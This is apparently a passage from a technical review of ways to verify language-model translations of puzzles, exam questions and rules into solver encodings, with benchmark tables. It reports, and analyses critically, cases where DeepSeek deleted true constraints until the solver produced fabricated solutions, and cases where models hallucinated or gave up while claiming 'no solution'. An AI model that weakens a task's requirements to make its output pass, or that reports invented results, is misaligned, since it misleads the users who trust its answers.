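These figures also roughly indicate how far a user could trust an encoding that the checks don't flag. Of the 5,020 logic encodings, DRAGO left about 2,260 correct ones and 50 wrong ones unflagged, for a coverage of 46% and a selective accuracy of 98%. Self-review left only about 370 unflagged, all correct, for a coverage of 7%. DRAGO would have been a fairly good way to select trustworthy answers on these problems, though Vaccarino and colleagues didn't present it as one.

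The main error these checks miss is an encoding that omits part of the text but still runs cleanly, which has been reported for all three kinds of problem. If the line `ana < ben` is missing from the speaker puzzle, the checks flag nothing because all the remaining lines are correct and the solver finds a solution.

Counting the statements in an encoding doesn't show whether a premise is missing. In the FOLIO problem about Tom the turkey, DRAGO's encoding had 12 statements but lacked the premise that every wild turkey belongs to one of the six types. Draft-and-Prune, a competing system, solved the problem with six statements. It has the model outline the logical structure of the premises in prose before writing any code, and the outline included the missing premise. A checker can detect an omission only by comparing the encoding with what the text requires, and DRAGO's fixed rules cover only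 details such as the number of objects.

### Translating the encoding back into words

In a round-trip check, a language model translates the encoding back into ordinary language, and the system or the user compares the result with the original problem text. This lets users check an encoding they can't read. If an incorrect constraint such as `ana == cho + 1` comes back as "Ana speaks immediately after Cho", anyone who knows the puzzle will see the mistake. The comparison is difficult to automate.

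*VeriTrans* (Liu et al., 2026) compares the two texts by how many words they share, giving more weight to rare words. This kind of score ignores word order. "Cho speaks immediately after Ana" and "Ana speaks immediately after Cho" contain the same words, so the reversed clue would get a perfect score.

The system, tested with versions of GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, gave the right verdict, satisfiable or unsatisfiable, for 94.46% of 2,100 logic puzzles. Keeping only the puzzles with a similarity score of at least 75% reduced coverage to 67.7% but did not improve accuracy, which was 94.2%.

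The score did predict whether the formula itself was right:

| Similarity score | Puzzles | Formula equivalent to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 800 | 98.3% |
| 80–90% | 471 | 95.6% |
| 70–80% | 277 | 85.2% |
| Below 70% | 552 | 54.1% |

Overall, about 84% of the formulas were equivalent to the reference and over 94% of the verdicts were right, so at least one verdict in ten was right even though its formula was wrong. This filter helps a user who wants to reuse the formula for other questions, but not one who only needs the verdict.

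In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) use a solver for the comparison. They translate a legal rule into logic, translate the result back into English, and then translate that English into logic again. The solver searches for a situation in which the two formal versions differ. If it returns `unsat`, no such situation exists and the two versions are equivalent. They tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 227 rules from two Texas codes, one on traffic and one on wildlife.

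On the first attempt, between 44.7% and 67.1% of the rules were equivalent, depending on the model and the code. A mismatch doesn't show which of the three translations went wrong, so a language model examines all the versions and picks the first faulty step, which the system then repairs. With Claude making the diagnosis, between 85.3% and 94.7% of the rules were equivalent after repair.

GPT-5.2's diagnoses aren't good evidence of where a mistake is, because they changed too much with the instructions. It placed the mistake in the first translation in 83% of its diagnoses for traffic rules and 97% for wildlife rules. When Amrollahi and colleagues removed the instruction to examine the steps in order, the share for traffic rules fell from 84% to 9% on a comparable set of cases.

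A more basic problem with the solver's comparison is that it never involves the original text. Suppose the first translation reverses the clue about Cho and the other two steps are accurate. The wrong formula is translated into a wrong English sentence and then back into the same wrong formula, so the solver confirms that the two formulas are equivalent. Amrollahi and colleagues give the example of a condition that the first translation drops. The English version doesn't contain it, so the second formal version won't either. The share of equivalent rules can also rise because the later steps were repaired, while the first translation stays the same.

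Equivalence is still some evidence that a rule kept its meaning, perhaps because rules that are hard to translate cause mistakes at every step. Amrollahi and colleagues used a separate, much smaller language model to judge whether each original rule and its English back-translation had the same meaning. It judged that the meaning had changed in about 16% of the rules that passed the solver's test and about 29% of those that failed. They describe this judge as noisy, so the exact rates are uncertain, but it compares the back-translation with the original text, which the solver can't do.

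A checker can also change the problem and see whether the answer changes as it should. If a delivery plan stays the same after every truck's capacity drops to zero, the encoding has probably left out the capacity limit. This could expose some of the omissions that DRAGO misses. Vaccarino and colleagues cite ReLoop, a 2026 system, as an example of this general approach, behavioral probing, for optimization models. Someone still has to read the text to decide which changes should affect the answer.

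### What these methods take from the benchmarks

None of the automatic methods looks up the correct answer while it is checking. But several of them receive information that a user with a new problem wouldn't have:

| Source | What reads the text again | What the method needs besides the text |
|---|---|---|
| *CP-SynC* | The same language model, when it writes the checkers | A fixed format for answers |
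| Raza and Milic-Frayling | The same language model, through its own comments | One to four worked examples |
| Vaccarino and colleagues | Fixed rules for object counts and certain phrases | In logic, a vocabulary from the benchmark; in planning, the official list of possible actions |
| Liu and colleagues | A word-similarity score | The benchmark's list of symbols, and reference formulas for training |
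| Amrollahi and colleagues | A small model that compares the rule with its back-translation | A vocabulary of almost 200 predicates, partly written by hand |

VeriTrans depends most clearly on an answer key, because Liu and colleagues fine-tuned its model on reference formulas. They also chose the 75% cutoff after comparing cutoffs on the benchmark. CP-SynC and semantic self-verification need the least, and a user could supply it.

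DRAGO is in between, because for ProverQA, Vaccarino and colleagues extracted the vocabulary from the reference formulas but never showed the model the formulas. The vocabulary reveals part of the solution by showing which distinctions matter. For example, if it lists "nice" and "kind" separately, a model is less likely to merge them as GPT-3.5 did.

Outside a benchmark, the user or the language model has to choose the vocabulary first, and a mistake there affects every later formula. In their survey, Brunello and colleagues found no work that directly evaluates how well language models choose a vocabulary.

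## What do uniqueness tests and repeated translations reveal?

Most logic puzzles are guaranteed to have exactly one solution. If an encoding of such a puzzle has no solution or several, the encoding is wrong. A program can check this without interpreting the clues or having an answer key.

### Forbid the first solution and search again

To test for uniqueness, a program finds a solution, adds a constraint that forbids it, and runs the solver again. CPMpy's *Obtaining multiple solutions*, part of the manual for a Python library of constraint solvers, shows how to do this by hand. It also describes a built-in function that can stop after two solutions, which is enough here. For the speaker puzzle in Z3:

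```python
s.check()                              # sat
m = s.model()                          # ana = 1, cho = 2, ben = 3
s.add(Or(ana != m[ana], ben != m[ben], cho != m[cho]))
print(s.check())                       # unsat, so there is no second order
```

The added line requires at least one speaker to move to a different slot. The table applies the same test to the three mistranslations from earlier:

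| Encoding | First search | Second search | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Ana, Cho, Ben | `unsat` | Passes |
| `ana < ben` missing | Ana, Cho, Ben | Ben, Ana, Cho | Fails, several solutions |
| `ben == 2` added | `unsat` | Not needed | Fails, no solution |
| `ana == cho + 1` instead of `cho == ana + 1` | Cho, Ana, Ben | `unsat` | Passes, but the order is wrong |

The uniqueness test detects the missing clue even when the solver happens to find the correct order first. Checking that order against the text could not reveal the omission. The uniqueness test can't detect the reversed clue, because that encoding also has exactly one solution.

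If the text allows exactly one solution, an encoding with none must be over-constrained, and one with several must be under-constrained. But an encoding with several solutions may also exclude the right one. Suppose the language model reverses the clue about Cho and also leaves out `ana < ben`. Two orders fit, Cho-Ana-Ben and Ben-Cho-Ana, and both are wrong. Adding the missing clue leaves only Cho-Ana-Ben, so the encoding then passes the uniqueness test with a wrong answer.

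People who write constraint models by hand use the same test. *Conjure Documentation, Release 2.3.0* (2019), the manual for a constraint-modeling tool, works through a puzzle in which letters stand for digits. The first version of the model lets two letters share a digit and has 1,155 solutions. Requiring different digits reduces these to 25, and also forbidding numbers that start with zero leaves only one. *EMMA* (2026) similarly advises AI agents that solve logic puzzles to exclude the first solution they find, solve again, and treat a second solution as a sign of a missing or wrongly encoded clue.

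The test catches some kinds of mistakes more often than others. Some puzzle generators remove clues one at a time while the solution stays unique. If no clue in the finished puzzle is redundant, leaving one out must allow a second solution, so the test will catch the omission. But removing redundant clues makes reversed clues harder to detect, because a reversed clue causes a contradiction when there are redundant clues, as in the version of the puzzle that adds "Ana speaks first".

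Sudoku puzzles can show how often altered constraints go undetected. *Hybrid Classification and Reasoning for Image-based Constraint Solving* (Mulamba, Mandi and colleagues, 2020) reports a test on 3,000 puzzles whose given digits were images of handwriting. A neural network read 94.75% of the digits correctly, but each puzzle had about 36, so most puzzles contained at least one error. When the network's best guesses were entered as fixed digits, the solver solved only 14.67% of the puzzles and found no solution for 84.43%. It returned a wrong grid for fewer than 1%, because a misread digit nearly always conflicted with the others.

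The solver then chose the most probable combination of digits that obeyed the rules of sudoku. This solved 92.33% of the puzzles, leaving about 230 wrong grids. Finally, a uniqueness test looked for a second grid with the same given digits. It rejected 18 combinations, and the solver then solved 18 more puzzles correctly. The other 212 or so wrong grids obeyed every rule, and each was the only solution for the given digits the solver had chosen. A misread digit replaces one constraint with another, as the reversed clue does, and here the test found only about 8% of such errors.

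### One correct option

A question can have a single correct answer even when the puzzle has many solutions. Law-school admission questions often describe a situation that allows many arrangements and then ask which of several statements must be true, or could be true. Exactly one option is supposed to be correct, so the program has to count correct options instead of arrangements.

Take the speaker puzzle with three options: (A) Ben speaks first, (B) Cho speaks second, (C) Ana speaks second. The correct option is B for both kinds of question:

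| Encoding | Which could be true? | Which must be true? |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | B | B |
| `ana < ben` missing | A, B, C | None |
| `ben == 2` added | None | A, B, C |
| Clue about Cho reversed | C | C |

With the contradictory encoding, every option "must" be true, because anything follows from a contradiction. So although finding no correct option is a good reason to discard the encoding, the cause could be too many constraints or too few, depending on the question.

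Ni, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-and-Prune*, built a system around discarding. For each question, it makes up to 20 independent attempts:

1. The language model drafts a plan in prose that lists the variables, their possible values, and how to encode each condition in the text. The model's output is deliberately varied at this step, so the plans differ.
2. The model turns the plan into a program, this time with as little randomness as possible.
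3. If the program doesn't run, the model gets up to two chances to repair it from the error message.
4. The solver finds which answer options the program supports.
5. The system discards the attempt unless exactly one option remains.
6. The surviving attempts vote, and the most common option becomes the answer.

On AR-LSAT, a set of 230 law-school questions, GPT-4 with 20 attempts scored 45.13% without the fifth step and 78.43% with it. Without it, going from one attempt to ten raised accuracy by about nine points, and ten more attempts added less than one point. With it, accuracy kept rising:

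| Model | Attempts | Questions answered | Correct among those answered | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 | 43.3% | 84.1% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4 | 20 | 91.7% | 85.5% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 44.6% | 89.4% | 39.9% |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 89.6% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

Ni and colleagues call the third column the execution rate, but a question counts only if at least one program ran and supported exactly one option. The third column is therefore the system's coverage, and the fourth is its selective accuracy. Twenty attempts doubled coverage and left selective accuracy almost unchanged.

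The single-attempt results show why repetition worked so well. GPT-4o answered 39.9% of the questions correctly and about 4.7% incorrectly. The system detected failures on the other 55.4% and discarded those attempts. Nearly all of the discarded programs had probably run, since 97% of programs did in a separate test with the same number of repairs. A vote among the remaining answers from many independent attempts is right whenever the correct option is more common than any single wrong one, even if most attempts fail.

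The plans matter mainly because they vary. With GPT-4o and 20 attempts, accuracy was 60.2% at the least random setting for the plans and 78.0% at the standard setting. About 39% of individual attempts were correct at both settings, but the share of questions with at least one correct attempt rose from 61.3% to 83.9%. At a still more random setting, individual attempts were correct less often and accuracy fell to 70.9%.

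An appendix sorts the questions that the system still got wrong after 20 attempts:

| What went wrong | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The system discarded every attempt | 19 | 24 |
| Some attempts survived, but none was correct | 16 | 13 |
| A correct attempt survived but lost the vote | 16 | 13 |
| Total | 51 | 50 |

In the first row, the user gets no answer and knows it. The other two rows show wrong answers that passed the test, 32 with GPT-4 and 26 with GPT-4o. Some of these may reflect errors in the answer key, because Ni and colleagues found eight wrong labels and one mismatched question in the test set.

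Raza and Milic-Frayling's stricter method, semantic self-verification, answered only about a fifth of these questions with GPT-4 but made no mistakes. The uniqueness test lets a system answer four times as many, but about one answer in seven is wrong.

Discarding also loses useful information, because a program that supports two of five options has still ruled out three. When Ni and colleagues gave such programs half a vote, divided among the options they supported, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 81.7%. Either way, repetition uses many tokens (word fragments), about 125,000 per question for 20 attempts.

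On the other three sets of problems, discarding attempts that didn't produce exactly one answer made almost no difference. Accuracy was already above 98%, so it had little room to rise. A second reason probably applies to ProofWriter, where "Unknown" is a possible answer. An encoding that lacks a premise will often return "Unknown", which counts as exactly one answer, so the attempt is kept. Of the encodings that run, only those with contradictory premises could fail the test.

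### Feedback on zebra puzzles

When a translation fails a test, a system can also request a better one. Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues do this in *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026) for zebra puzzles, in which clues determine who lives in each of several houses and what pet, drink or car each person has. Each puzzle has one solution by design.

The solver works on *exact cover* problems. Its input is a list of items and a list of options, each covering some of the items, and it must choose options that together cover every item exactly once. For example, if the items are the letters a to g, the options "ce", "adf" and "bg" cover each letter once. In a zebra puzzle, each clue is an item, and its options are the different ways to satisfy it. The clue "Cho speaks immediately after Ana" would have two options, one with Ana first and Cho second, and the other with Ana second and Cho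 third. Solvers of this kind can list several solutions without an added constraint to exclude those already found.

Instead of writing the options itself, the language model calls one ready-made function per clue, such as "directly left of", and fills in the names. If the solver finds no solution, the model receives the message "OVERCONSTRAINED", and if it finds several, "UNDERCONSTRAINED". Both messages list the previous calls and include an instruction to change at least one of them, but neither identifies the faulty clue.

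Skaisgiris and colleagues tested five small open models on ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 puzzles, and on ZebraExtreme, their own set of 400 larger ones:

| Model | ZebraLogic, no feedback | ZebraLogic, with feedback | ZebraExtreme, no feedback | ZebraExtreme, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 | 97.9% | 97.9% | 58.75% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 92.7% | 95.0% | 43.75% | 46.75% |
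| Magistral Small | 85.1% | 88.3% | 51.5% | 53.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 69.4% | 84.7% | 75.25% | 84.75% |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 30.2% | 39.4% | 54.5% | 60.25% |

The model also receives a message when it makes too few or too many function calls, so these gains don't come from the uniqueness test alone. The two models that gained most, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 Thinking, reason at length before they answer. Without feedback, both did better on the larger puzzles, with a limit of 30,720 tokens, than on the smaller ones, with a limit of 4,096. On the smaller ones, they probably often ran out of tokens before finishing their function calls, and the message about missing calls could have helped them. For the other three models, feedback added between zero and about three points.

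One of Devstral's failures shows how a wrong reading can pass a uniqueness test. The puzzle has two houses and lists pets (cat or dog) separately from animals (horse or cat). One clue says that the pop fan lives directly to the left of "the person who has a cat". The puzzle's author meant the pet, but the model encoded the animal. Skaisgiris and colleagues report that the solver found no solution and attribute this to a contradiction between the clues. But the function calls they list have exactly one solution, which wrongly gives each resident the other's pet and animal, so something else must have stopped the solver. If the solver had worked as intended, the system would have accepted this solution as unique. Even a careful reader might misread the clue, and counting solutions can't show which reading is right because both give exactly one.

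### Problems without a single answer

Most practical problems have many acceptable answers. A hospital may have thousands of valid rosters, so finding a second one reveals nothing about whether the encoding is correct. But if the solver finds no roster and the manager knows that a workable one exists, the encoding may be wrong.

*Pattern-Based Constraint Satisfaction and Logic Puzzles* (2013) points out that the puzzle's creator has to ensure a unique solution because the rules don't guarantee one, so anyone who relies on uniqueness to solve the puzzle is trusting the creator. Some well-known puzzles turned out to have several solutions, although their creators had promised one. A faithful encoding of such a puzzle fails the uniqueness test, and a system that insists on one solution would then push the language model to invent a clue.

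Voting has a similar difficulty when a problem has several correct answers, because a common error can get more votes than any one of them. Suppose 60% of a model's encodings are faithful, but their solutions are spread evenly over six equally good rosters, while 20% make the same mistake and return the same bad roster. Each good roster gets 10% of the votes, so the bad one wins. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) describes this effect in programs written by language models.

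Optimization problems partly avoid this difficulty, because encodings that produce different solutions can still agree on the best value. In one experiment, Vaccarino and colleagues drew three encodings per problem and, for optimization problems, chose a solution whose value at least two of the encodings had reached. They had no basis for a vote on problems that ask only for a valid solution, so they took the first encoding that produced one.

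### Voting needs independent errors

Repeated translation helps only if the errors differ from one attempt to the next. In the same experiment, Vaccarino and colleagues compared the selected encoding with an upper limit, the share of problems for which at least one of the three encodings was correct:

| Problems and model | One encoding | Selected from three | At least one of three correct |
|---|---|---|---|
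| ProverQA, Sonnet 4.6 | 77.2% | 77.2% | 78.0% |
| ProverQA, Haiku 4.5 | 77.1% | 78.2% | 79.2% |
| FOLIO, Haiku 4.5 | 75.0% | 78.6% | 80.2% |
| CP-Bench, Haiku 4.5 | 36.5% | 47.6% | 50.8% |
| Planetarium, Sonnet 4.6 | 79.7% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

Sonnet's three encodings gave different results for only 7 of the 500 ProverQA problems. Accepting a result whenever all three agreed would have meant accepting the other 493, more than a fifth of which were failures. Even a perfect method of choosing among the three could not have raised accuracy above 78.0%, far below what DRAGO's repairs achieved. If Sonnet's errors had been independent and equally likely on every problem, a majority vote of three would have been right about 87% of the time, and at least one encoding would have been right for almost 99% of the problems.

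Misread wording explains some of this, since a model that misreads "either ... or" will probably misread it every time. Likewise, translating one of Planetarium's defective problem texts three times gives the same wrong description three times. Haiku gained much more on CP-Bench, where many failures were programs that didn't run. Another attempt can replace a program that crashed, and the system can detect which one to keep.

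The same difference probably explains why repetition worked so well for Draft-and-Prune. With GPT-4 and GPT-4o on law-school questions, most faulty programs were detectable because they supported no option or several, and the varied plans gave each new attempt a real chance of doing better. On ProverQA, a faulty encoding usually returns "true", "false" or "uncertain", just as a correct one does, and the three encodings came from the same prompt without separate plans.

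Using different models makes the errors somewhat more independent. *X-Coder* (2026) tested this on 500 programming tasks, where sampled programs vote on the correct output for each test. Votes by two programs from DeepSeek-R1 and two from Qwen3-235B were 2.64 percentage points more accurate than votes by four from DeepSeek-R1. The paper notes that mixing models can't rule out shared errors, and the work on semantic triangulation also notes that different models make some of the same mistakes.

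Disagreement between encodings is more informative than agreement. When only one answer can be right, two different answers show that at least one encoding is wrong, and the difference between them can help a person find the clue to recheck. If one encoding of the speaker puzzle gives Ana, Cho, Ben and another gives Cho, Ana, Ben, they differ only in whether Ana or Cho speaks first, so the user only has to reread the sentence about Cho to choose between them.

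## What can be recovered from a verdict of no solution?

As Sarkar argues, a model can't tell from an `unsat` verdict alone whether to correct its encoding or report that the problem is impossible. But a solver can also show which constraints conflict, and a single valid solution, if one is known, can show which constraint is false.

### Starting over, or reporting that nothing was found

The simplest response is to discard the encoding and start again, as Kesseli, O'Hearn and Cabral (2025) do in *Logic.py*. In this system from Meta, Llama 3.1 70B describes a puzzle in a small language based on Python, and a program converts the description into constraints for a solver. If the constraints contradict each other, the system returns to the first step without giving the model any information about the failed attempt. It solved 91.4% of the zebra puzzles in ZebraLogic, compared with 24.9% for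 the same model without a solver. Kesseli and colleagues didn't measure how much the restarts contributed, and they leave open whether the model would do better if its prompt included the contradiction.

Restarting makes sense for these puzzles because each has a solution, so every contradiction comes from a mistake. If a problem has no solution, restarting makes a wrong answer more likely. The system discards any faithful encoding of the problem because it is unsatisfiable, so only a mistaken encoding can end the loop with a solution. If each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a false solution, a system that makes up to 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of returning one.

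A system can also tell the model that the solver found no solution and ask for a revision, as Amonkar and colleagues did with planning problems. The model can then make the encoding satisfiable by removing either a false constraint or a true one. In the speaker puzzle with the invented clue `ben == 2`, deleting that clue gives the right order, Ana, Cho, Ben, but deleting "Cho speaks immediately after Ana" gives Ana, Ben, Cho, which violates the text. Z3 returns `sat` in both cases, so a system that stops at the first solution will accept either revision.

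### Finding the constraints that conflict

A *minimal unsatisfiable core* is a set of constraints that cannot all hold together, but can once any one of them is removed. The simplest way to find one is *deletion filtering*. The program removes one constraint and runs the solver on the rest. If the rest is still unsatisfiable, the program discards that constraint for good. Otherwise, it puts the constraint back. The program tests each constraint once, so an encoding with 50 constraints takes 50 queries.

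For the speaker puzzle with the invented clue, three queries are enough. The slot limits and the one-speaker-per-slot rule stay in place throughout:

| Clue removed | Clues left | Result | What happens to the removed clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana speaks before Ben | Cho immediately after Ana; Ben second | `unsat` | Discarded |
| Cho speaks immediately after Ana | Ben second | `sat` | Put back |
| Ben speaks second | Cho immediately after Ana | `sat` | Put back |

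The core is "Cho speaks immediately after Ana" and "Ben speaks second". These two clues conflict even without the first clue. If Ben is in slot 2, only slots 1 and 3 are left for Ana and Cho, so Cho can't speak immediately after Ana.

The solver has no basis for preferring one of the two clues, so someone has to check both against the text, which contains only the clue about Cho. With three clues the core saves little reading, but in a roster with hundreds of constraints it could save a lot. If the text did contain both clues, the problem would be impossible, and the core would give the organizer a short explanation and a choice of which requirement to drop.

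If the problem has a solution and the lines outside the filter are correct, every core contains at least one constraint that the text doesn't support. Otherwise the valid solution would satisfy the whole core, and there would be no conflict. But one core need not contain every mistake. Suppose the language model also invents `cho == 3`. The encoding now has two minimal cores:

- Cho immediately after Ana, and Ben second.
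- Cho immediately after Ana, Ana before Ben, and Cho third.

Deletion filtering returns only one of them, and which one depends on the order in which it tries the clues. If the model removes the invented clue in that core, the encoding is still unsatisfiable, and the system needs a second round to find the other mistake. The example also shows that a minimal core, though it contains nothing superfluous, may not be the smallest core in the encoding.

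Mistakes in lines that the filter doesn't test are more misleading. Suppose the model gets all the clues right but writes `2 <= ana` instead of `1 <= ana` in the slot limits. If Ana speaks before Ben, she must now be in slot 2 and Ben in slot 3, which leaves no slot for Cho, who must also speak after Ana. Deletion filtering returns these two clues as the core. A reader who finds both in the text may conclude that the puzzle is impossible, although the mistake is in the slot limits. Testing the slot limits too would avoid this, but it would take more queries and produce a longer core.

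Programmers often check such background data separately. The newsletter article *Solving LinkedIn Queens with SMT* encodes a puzzle on a nine-by-nine grid divided into colored regions, which its author had to type in. The author expected to make a mistake and to get no useful information about it from the solver, and so added two checks. One confirms that every square belongs to exactly one region, and the other prints the regions so that a person can compare them with the picture.

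### Does a core lead to better revisions?

Sarkar tested this by giving language models either the verdict alone or a minimal core. His 77 problems cover seven domains: graph coloring, knapsack packing, team assignment, seating, timetabling, duty scheduling and Latin squares, which are grids where each symbol appears once in every row and column. Two open-weight models, gemma4:31b and deepseek-v3.2, translated the problems into answer set programs for the solver clingo. A separate program, written without a language model, determined which problems had solutions.

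When an encoding failed, the model had up to three chances to revise it. In one setup, the model received only the message that clingo had found no answer set. In the other, it received a minimal core and an instruction to correct or remove any constraint that misstated the problem, or to leave the encoding unchanged if the problem itself was infeasible. Computing the core didn't require an answer key, because deletion filtering used only the model's encoding.

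Fourteen of the problems had no solution. The table shows how many of them received a fabricated one:

| Model | Direct answer, no solver | Solver with bare message | Solver with core |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma4:31b | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| deepseek-v3.2 | 0 | 11 | 1 |

DeepSeek fabricated no solutions when it answered directly, so its 11 fabricated solutions came from the repair loop. Sarkar explains that DeepSeek deleted true constraints until the solver returned a solution. The solver guarantees only that a solution satisfies the final encoding, which DeepSeek had changed. Sarkar's claim that the solver route never fabricates a solution holds only for gemma.

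The drop from 11 to 1 is very unlikely to be chance, even with a sample this small. The cause is less clear, because only the second message told the model that the problem might be infeasible and that it could leave the encoding alone. That instruction could have reduced the fabrications without any core, although Sarkar describes the two setups as differing only in the information they give.

In the four-point coloring problem, DeepSeek weakened its coloring rule after the bare message. After the message with the core, it judged the rule correct, left it unchanged through every round, and rightly reported that no coloring existed. But the core contained only the rule that connected points must not share a color. That was the only rule the coloring had to obey, so the core didn't narrow the search for a mistake. To separate the effect of the instruction from that of the core, Sarkar would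 have needed a third setup with the instruction but no core.

The core made almost no difference to gemma, which solved or correctly rejected 65 of the 77 problems without repair, 68 with the bare message and 69 with the core. All 12 initial failures were in duty scheduling, where each day needs a set number of workers and each worker has a shift limit. These constraints require counting across the whole roster, whereas a coloring rule compares only two points at a time. Even with the core, gemma got only four of the 12 right.

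One of the successful repairs was to a roster for six workers over five days. The core contained seven constraints: the staffing requirement for the last day and the six workers' shift limits. Gemma identified that it had made the last day's requirement stricter than the text did, relaxed it, and got a valid roster on the next run. Sarkar concludes that in the cases that used up all three revisions, the model could not write the required encoding. A core can point to a faulty counting rule, but the model must still be able to write a correct one.

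The evidence for cores as feedback therefore comes from one model and 14 problems. Sarkar acknowledges the reliance on a single model and calls for tests on others. DeepSeek also answers impossible requests outside his benchmark. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested language models on 270 coding requests that no program could satisfy. DeepSeek-V3.2 hallucinated an answer to 53% of them and Gemma 4 31B to 29%. Those tests had no repair loop, so the difference between the models may have other causes.

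Cores can also locate contradictions among a model's answers. In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model answers a series of questions about the same problem, and a program adds each answer to the problem as a constraint. If an answer makes the set unsatisfiable, a core shows which earlier answers it conflicts with. When the solver can't supply a core, the program removes constraints one at a time, as deletion filtering does.

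### One valid solution exposes the false constraint

A core only narrows the search for a mistake, but a single known solution can complete it. The user inserts the solution's values into the encoding and evaluates each line. For the speaker puzzle, the known order is Ana, Cho, Ben:

| Line | With Ana 1, Cho 2, Ben 3 |
|---|---|
| `ana < ben` | True |
| `cho == ana + 1` | True |
| `ben == 2` | **False** |

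If the known order is valid, any line it violates must be wrong. An unsatisfiable encoding has at least one such line, because otherwise the order would satisfy it. The test requires no search and covers the background lines, so it would also find `2 <= ana`. If the model had invented both `ben == 2` and `cho == 3`, one pass would find both.

Testing an encoding this way requires a valid solution, which people often have even when they are looking for a better one. A hospital might have a handmade roster and want a cheaper one. It might also have last month's roster, which it can use to test last month's version of the encoding before changing the dates and staff.

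The test detects only lines that exclude the known solution. An invented clue `ben == 3` would pass because Ben happens to be in slot 3, and a missing clue leaves no line to test. Removing the false lines gives the encoding a solution, but it may still be wrong, so the user has to check it against the text.

In *A Solver-in-the-Loop Framework for Improving LLMs on Answer Set Programming*, Schrader, Lange and colleagues (2026) use known solutions in this way to train language models. A model encodes a logic puzzle one clue at a time and writes five versions of each step. The solver runs each version together with the lines accepted so far. A version passes if the known solution is still among the results, and fails if it produces an error or a warning, makes the encoding unsatisfiable, or leaves only wrong solutions.

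Checking against a known solution works on unfinished encodings because adding a constraint can only remove solutions. If a new line rules out the known solution, no later line can restore it, so the new line must be wrong. Without a known solution, a correct line can appear to be the error. Suppose the model encodes "Ana speaks before Ben", then the invented `ben == 2`, then "Cho speaks immediately after Ana". The first two lines still allow the order Ana, Ben, Cho, so the contradiction appears only when the third line is added, although that line is correct. The program would have rejected `ben == 2` immediately if it had the known order to compare against.

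From 50 training puzzles, Schrader and colleagues collected 1,546 examples written by Llama-3.3 70B and trained the same model on them. Its accuracy on 74 other puzzles rose from 31.1% to 55.4%. The method needs only the puzzles and their solutions, not handwritten encodings. But an encoding that is too weak also passes the check, because it doesn't exclude the known solution, and Schrader and colleagues acknowledge that the accepted examples may contain mistakes.

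When the trained model works on a new puzzle, the solution isn't known, so the system scores each version by the number of solutions M that remain. The score is 1/M, minus one point for each of three faults: an error or warning, no solutions, or more solutions than a set maximum. If every version has a negative score, the system generates more. It can also go back to an earlier clue and choose a different version there, which helps when the mistake was in an earlier line. With this search, accuracy rose to 66.8%.

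Stricter versions score higher, including some that are too strict. Suppose a clue is only that Ana speaks before Cho. The correct line, `ana < cho`, leaves three of the six possible orders and scores 1/3. The line `cho == ana + 1` wrongly requires Cho to speak immediately after Ana, but it leaves two orders and scores 1/2. The system would choose the wrong line and might not reach a contradiction until several clues later, if at all.

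Schrader and colleagues also test the background lines before adding any clues. For a puzzle with m kinds of things and n of each, those lines should allow exactly (n!)^(m−1) combinations. The speaker puzzle has two kinds, speakers and slots, with three of each, so there should be 3! = 6 orders. The faulty limit `2 <= ana` would leave only four. This check requires only the puzzle's size, not its solution, and it finds the kind of mistake that led to the misleading core above.

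### Can a language model recognize an impossible problem?

A model could also read the original text and judge whether a solution exists. Its answer might help a user decide whether to suspect the encoding, though it wouldn't prove anything. The answer's usefulness depends on whether the model can tell impossible problems from difficult ones.

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SATBench*, a set of 2,100 puzzles. Each starts as a logical formula that a solver has already classified, and GPT-4o turns it into a story with conditions, such as which musicians perform in which genres. The models had to decide without any tools whether all the conditions could hold together. These are some of the results on the hard puzzles, which have 31 to 50 conditions:

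| Model | Correct when a solution exists | Correct when none exists |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 91.1% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.4% | 83.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.5% | 42.1% |
| GPT-4o | 81.1% | 18.9% |
| Average of all models | 67.3% | 39.3% |

The two columns have to be read together. GPT-4o's scores are what a model would get by answering "satisfiable" 81.1% of the time regardless of the puzzle, so its verdicts gave no information about which of these puzzles had solutions. Most models also leaned toward "satisfiable", but DeepSeek-R1 leaned toward "unsatisfiable". Wei and colleagues suggest that unsatisfiable puzzles are harder because they can require an exhaustive search.

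Models also answered "satisfiable" without finding a solution. Across all difficulty levels, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the right verdict on 83.0% of the satisfiable puzzles, but its reasoning contained a valid assignment for only 46.1%. GPT-4o extracted and checked the assignments, and a human review of a sample matched its judgments 93% of the time.

*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) uses a scoring method that doesn't reward a model for favoring one answer. It pairs each unsatisfiable formula with a satisfiable one made by a small edit, such as negating one variable in one clause. A model gets credit only if it classifies both formulas in a pair correctly, so always answering "satisfiable" scores zero, even though it is correct for half of the individual formulas.

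With 25 variables, GPT-5 got 79% of the pairs right, while models not designed for extended reasoning typically got less than 20%. With 50 variables, GPT-5's score fell to 35%, and only about a fifth of its runs finished before the time limit. Conventional solvers handle formulas of that size easily. The formulas were random and abstract, so they may be harder for a language model than a roster of similar size. But the small edits resemble the effect of one mistranslated clue.

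An answer of "no solution" can also mean that the model gave up. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on problems about people's preferences, some of which had no valid outcome. GPT-5.2 could largely recognize the impossible ones at problem size n = 10, but not at n = 30. Some models answered "no solution" far more often on the larger problems, apparently because they had stopped trying to solve them. This raised their scores on the impossible problems even though they had not become better at detecting them.

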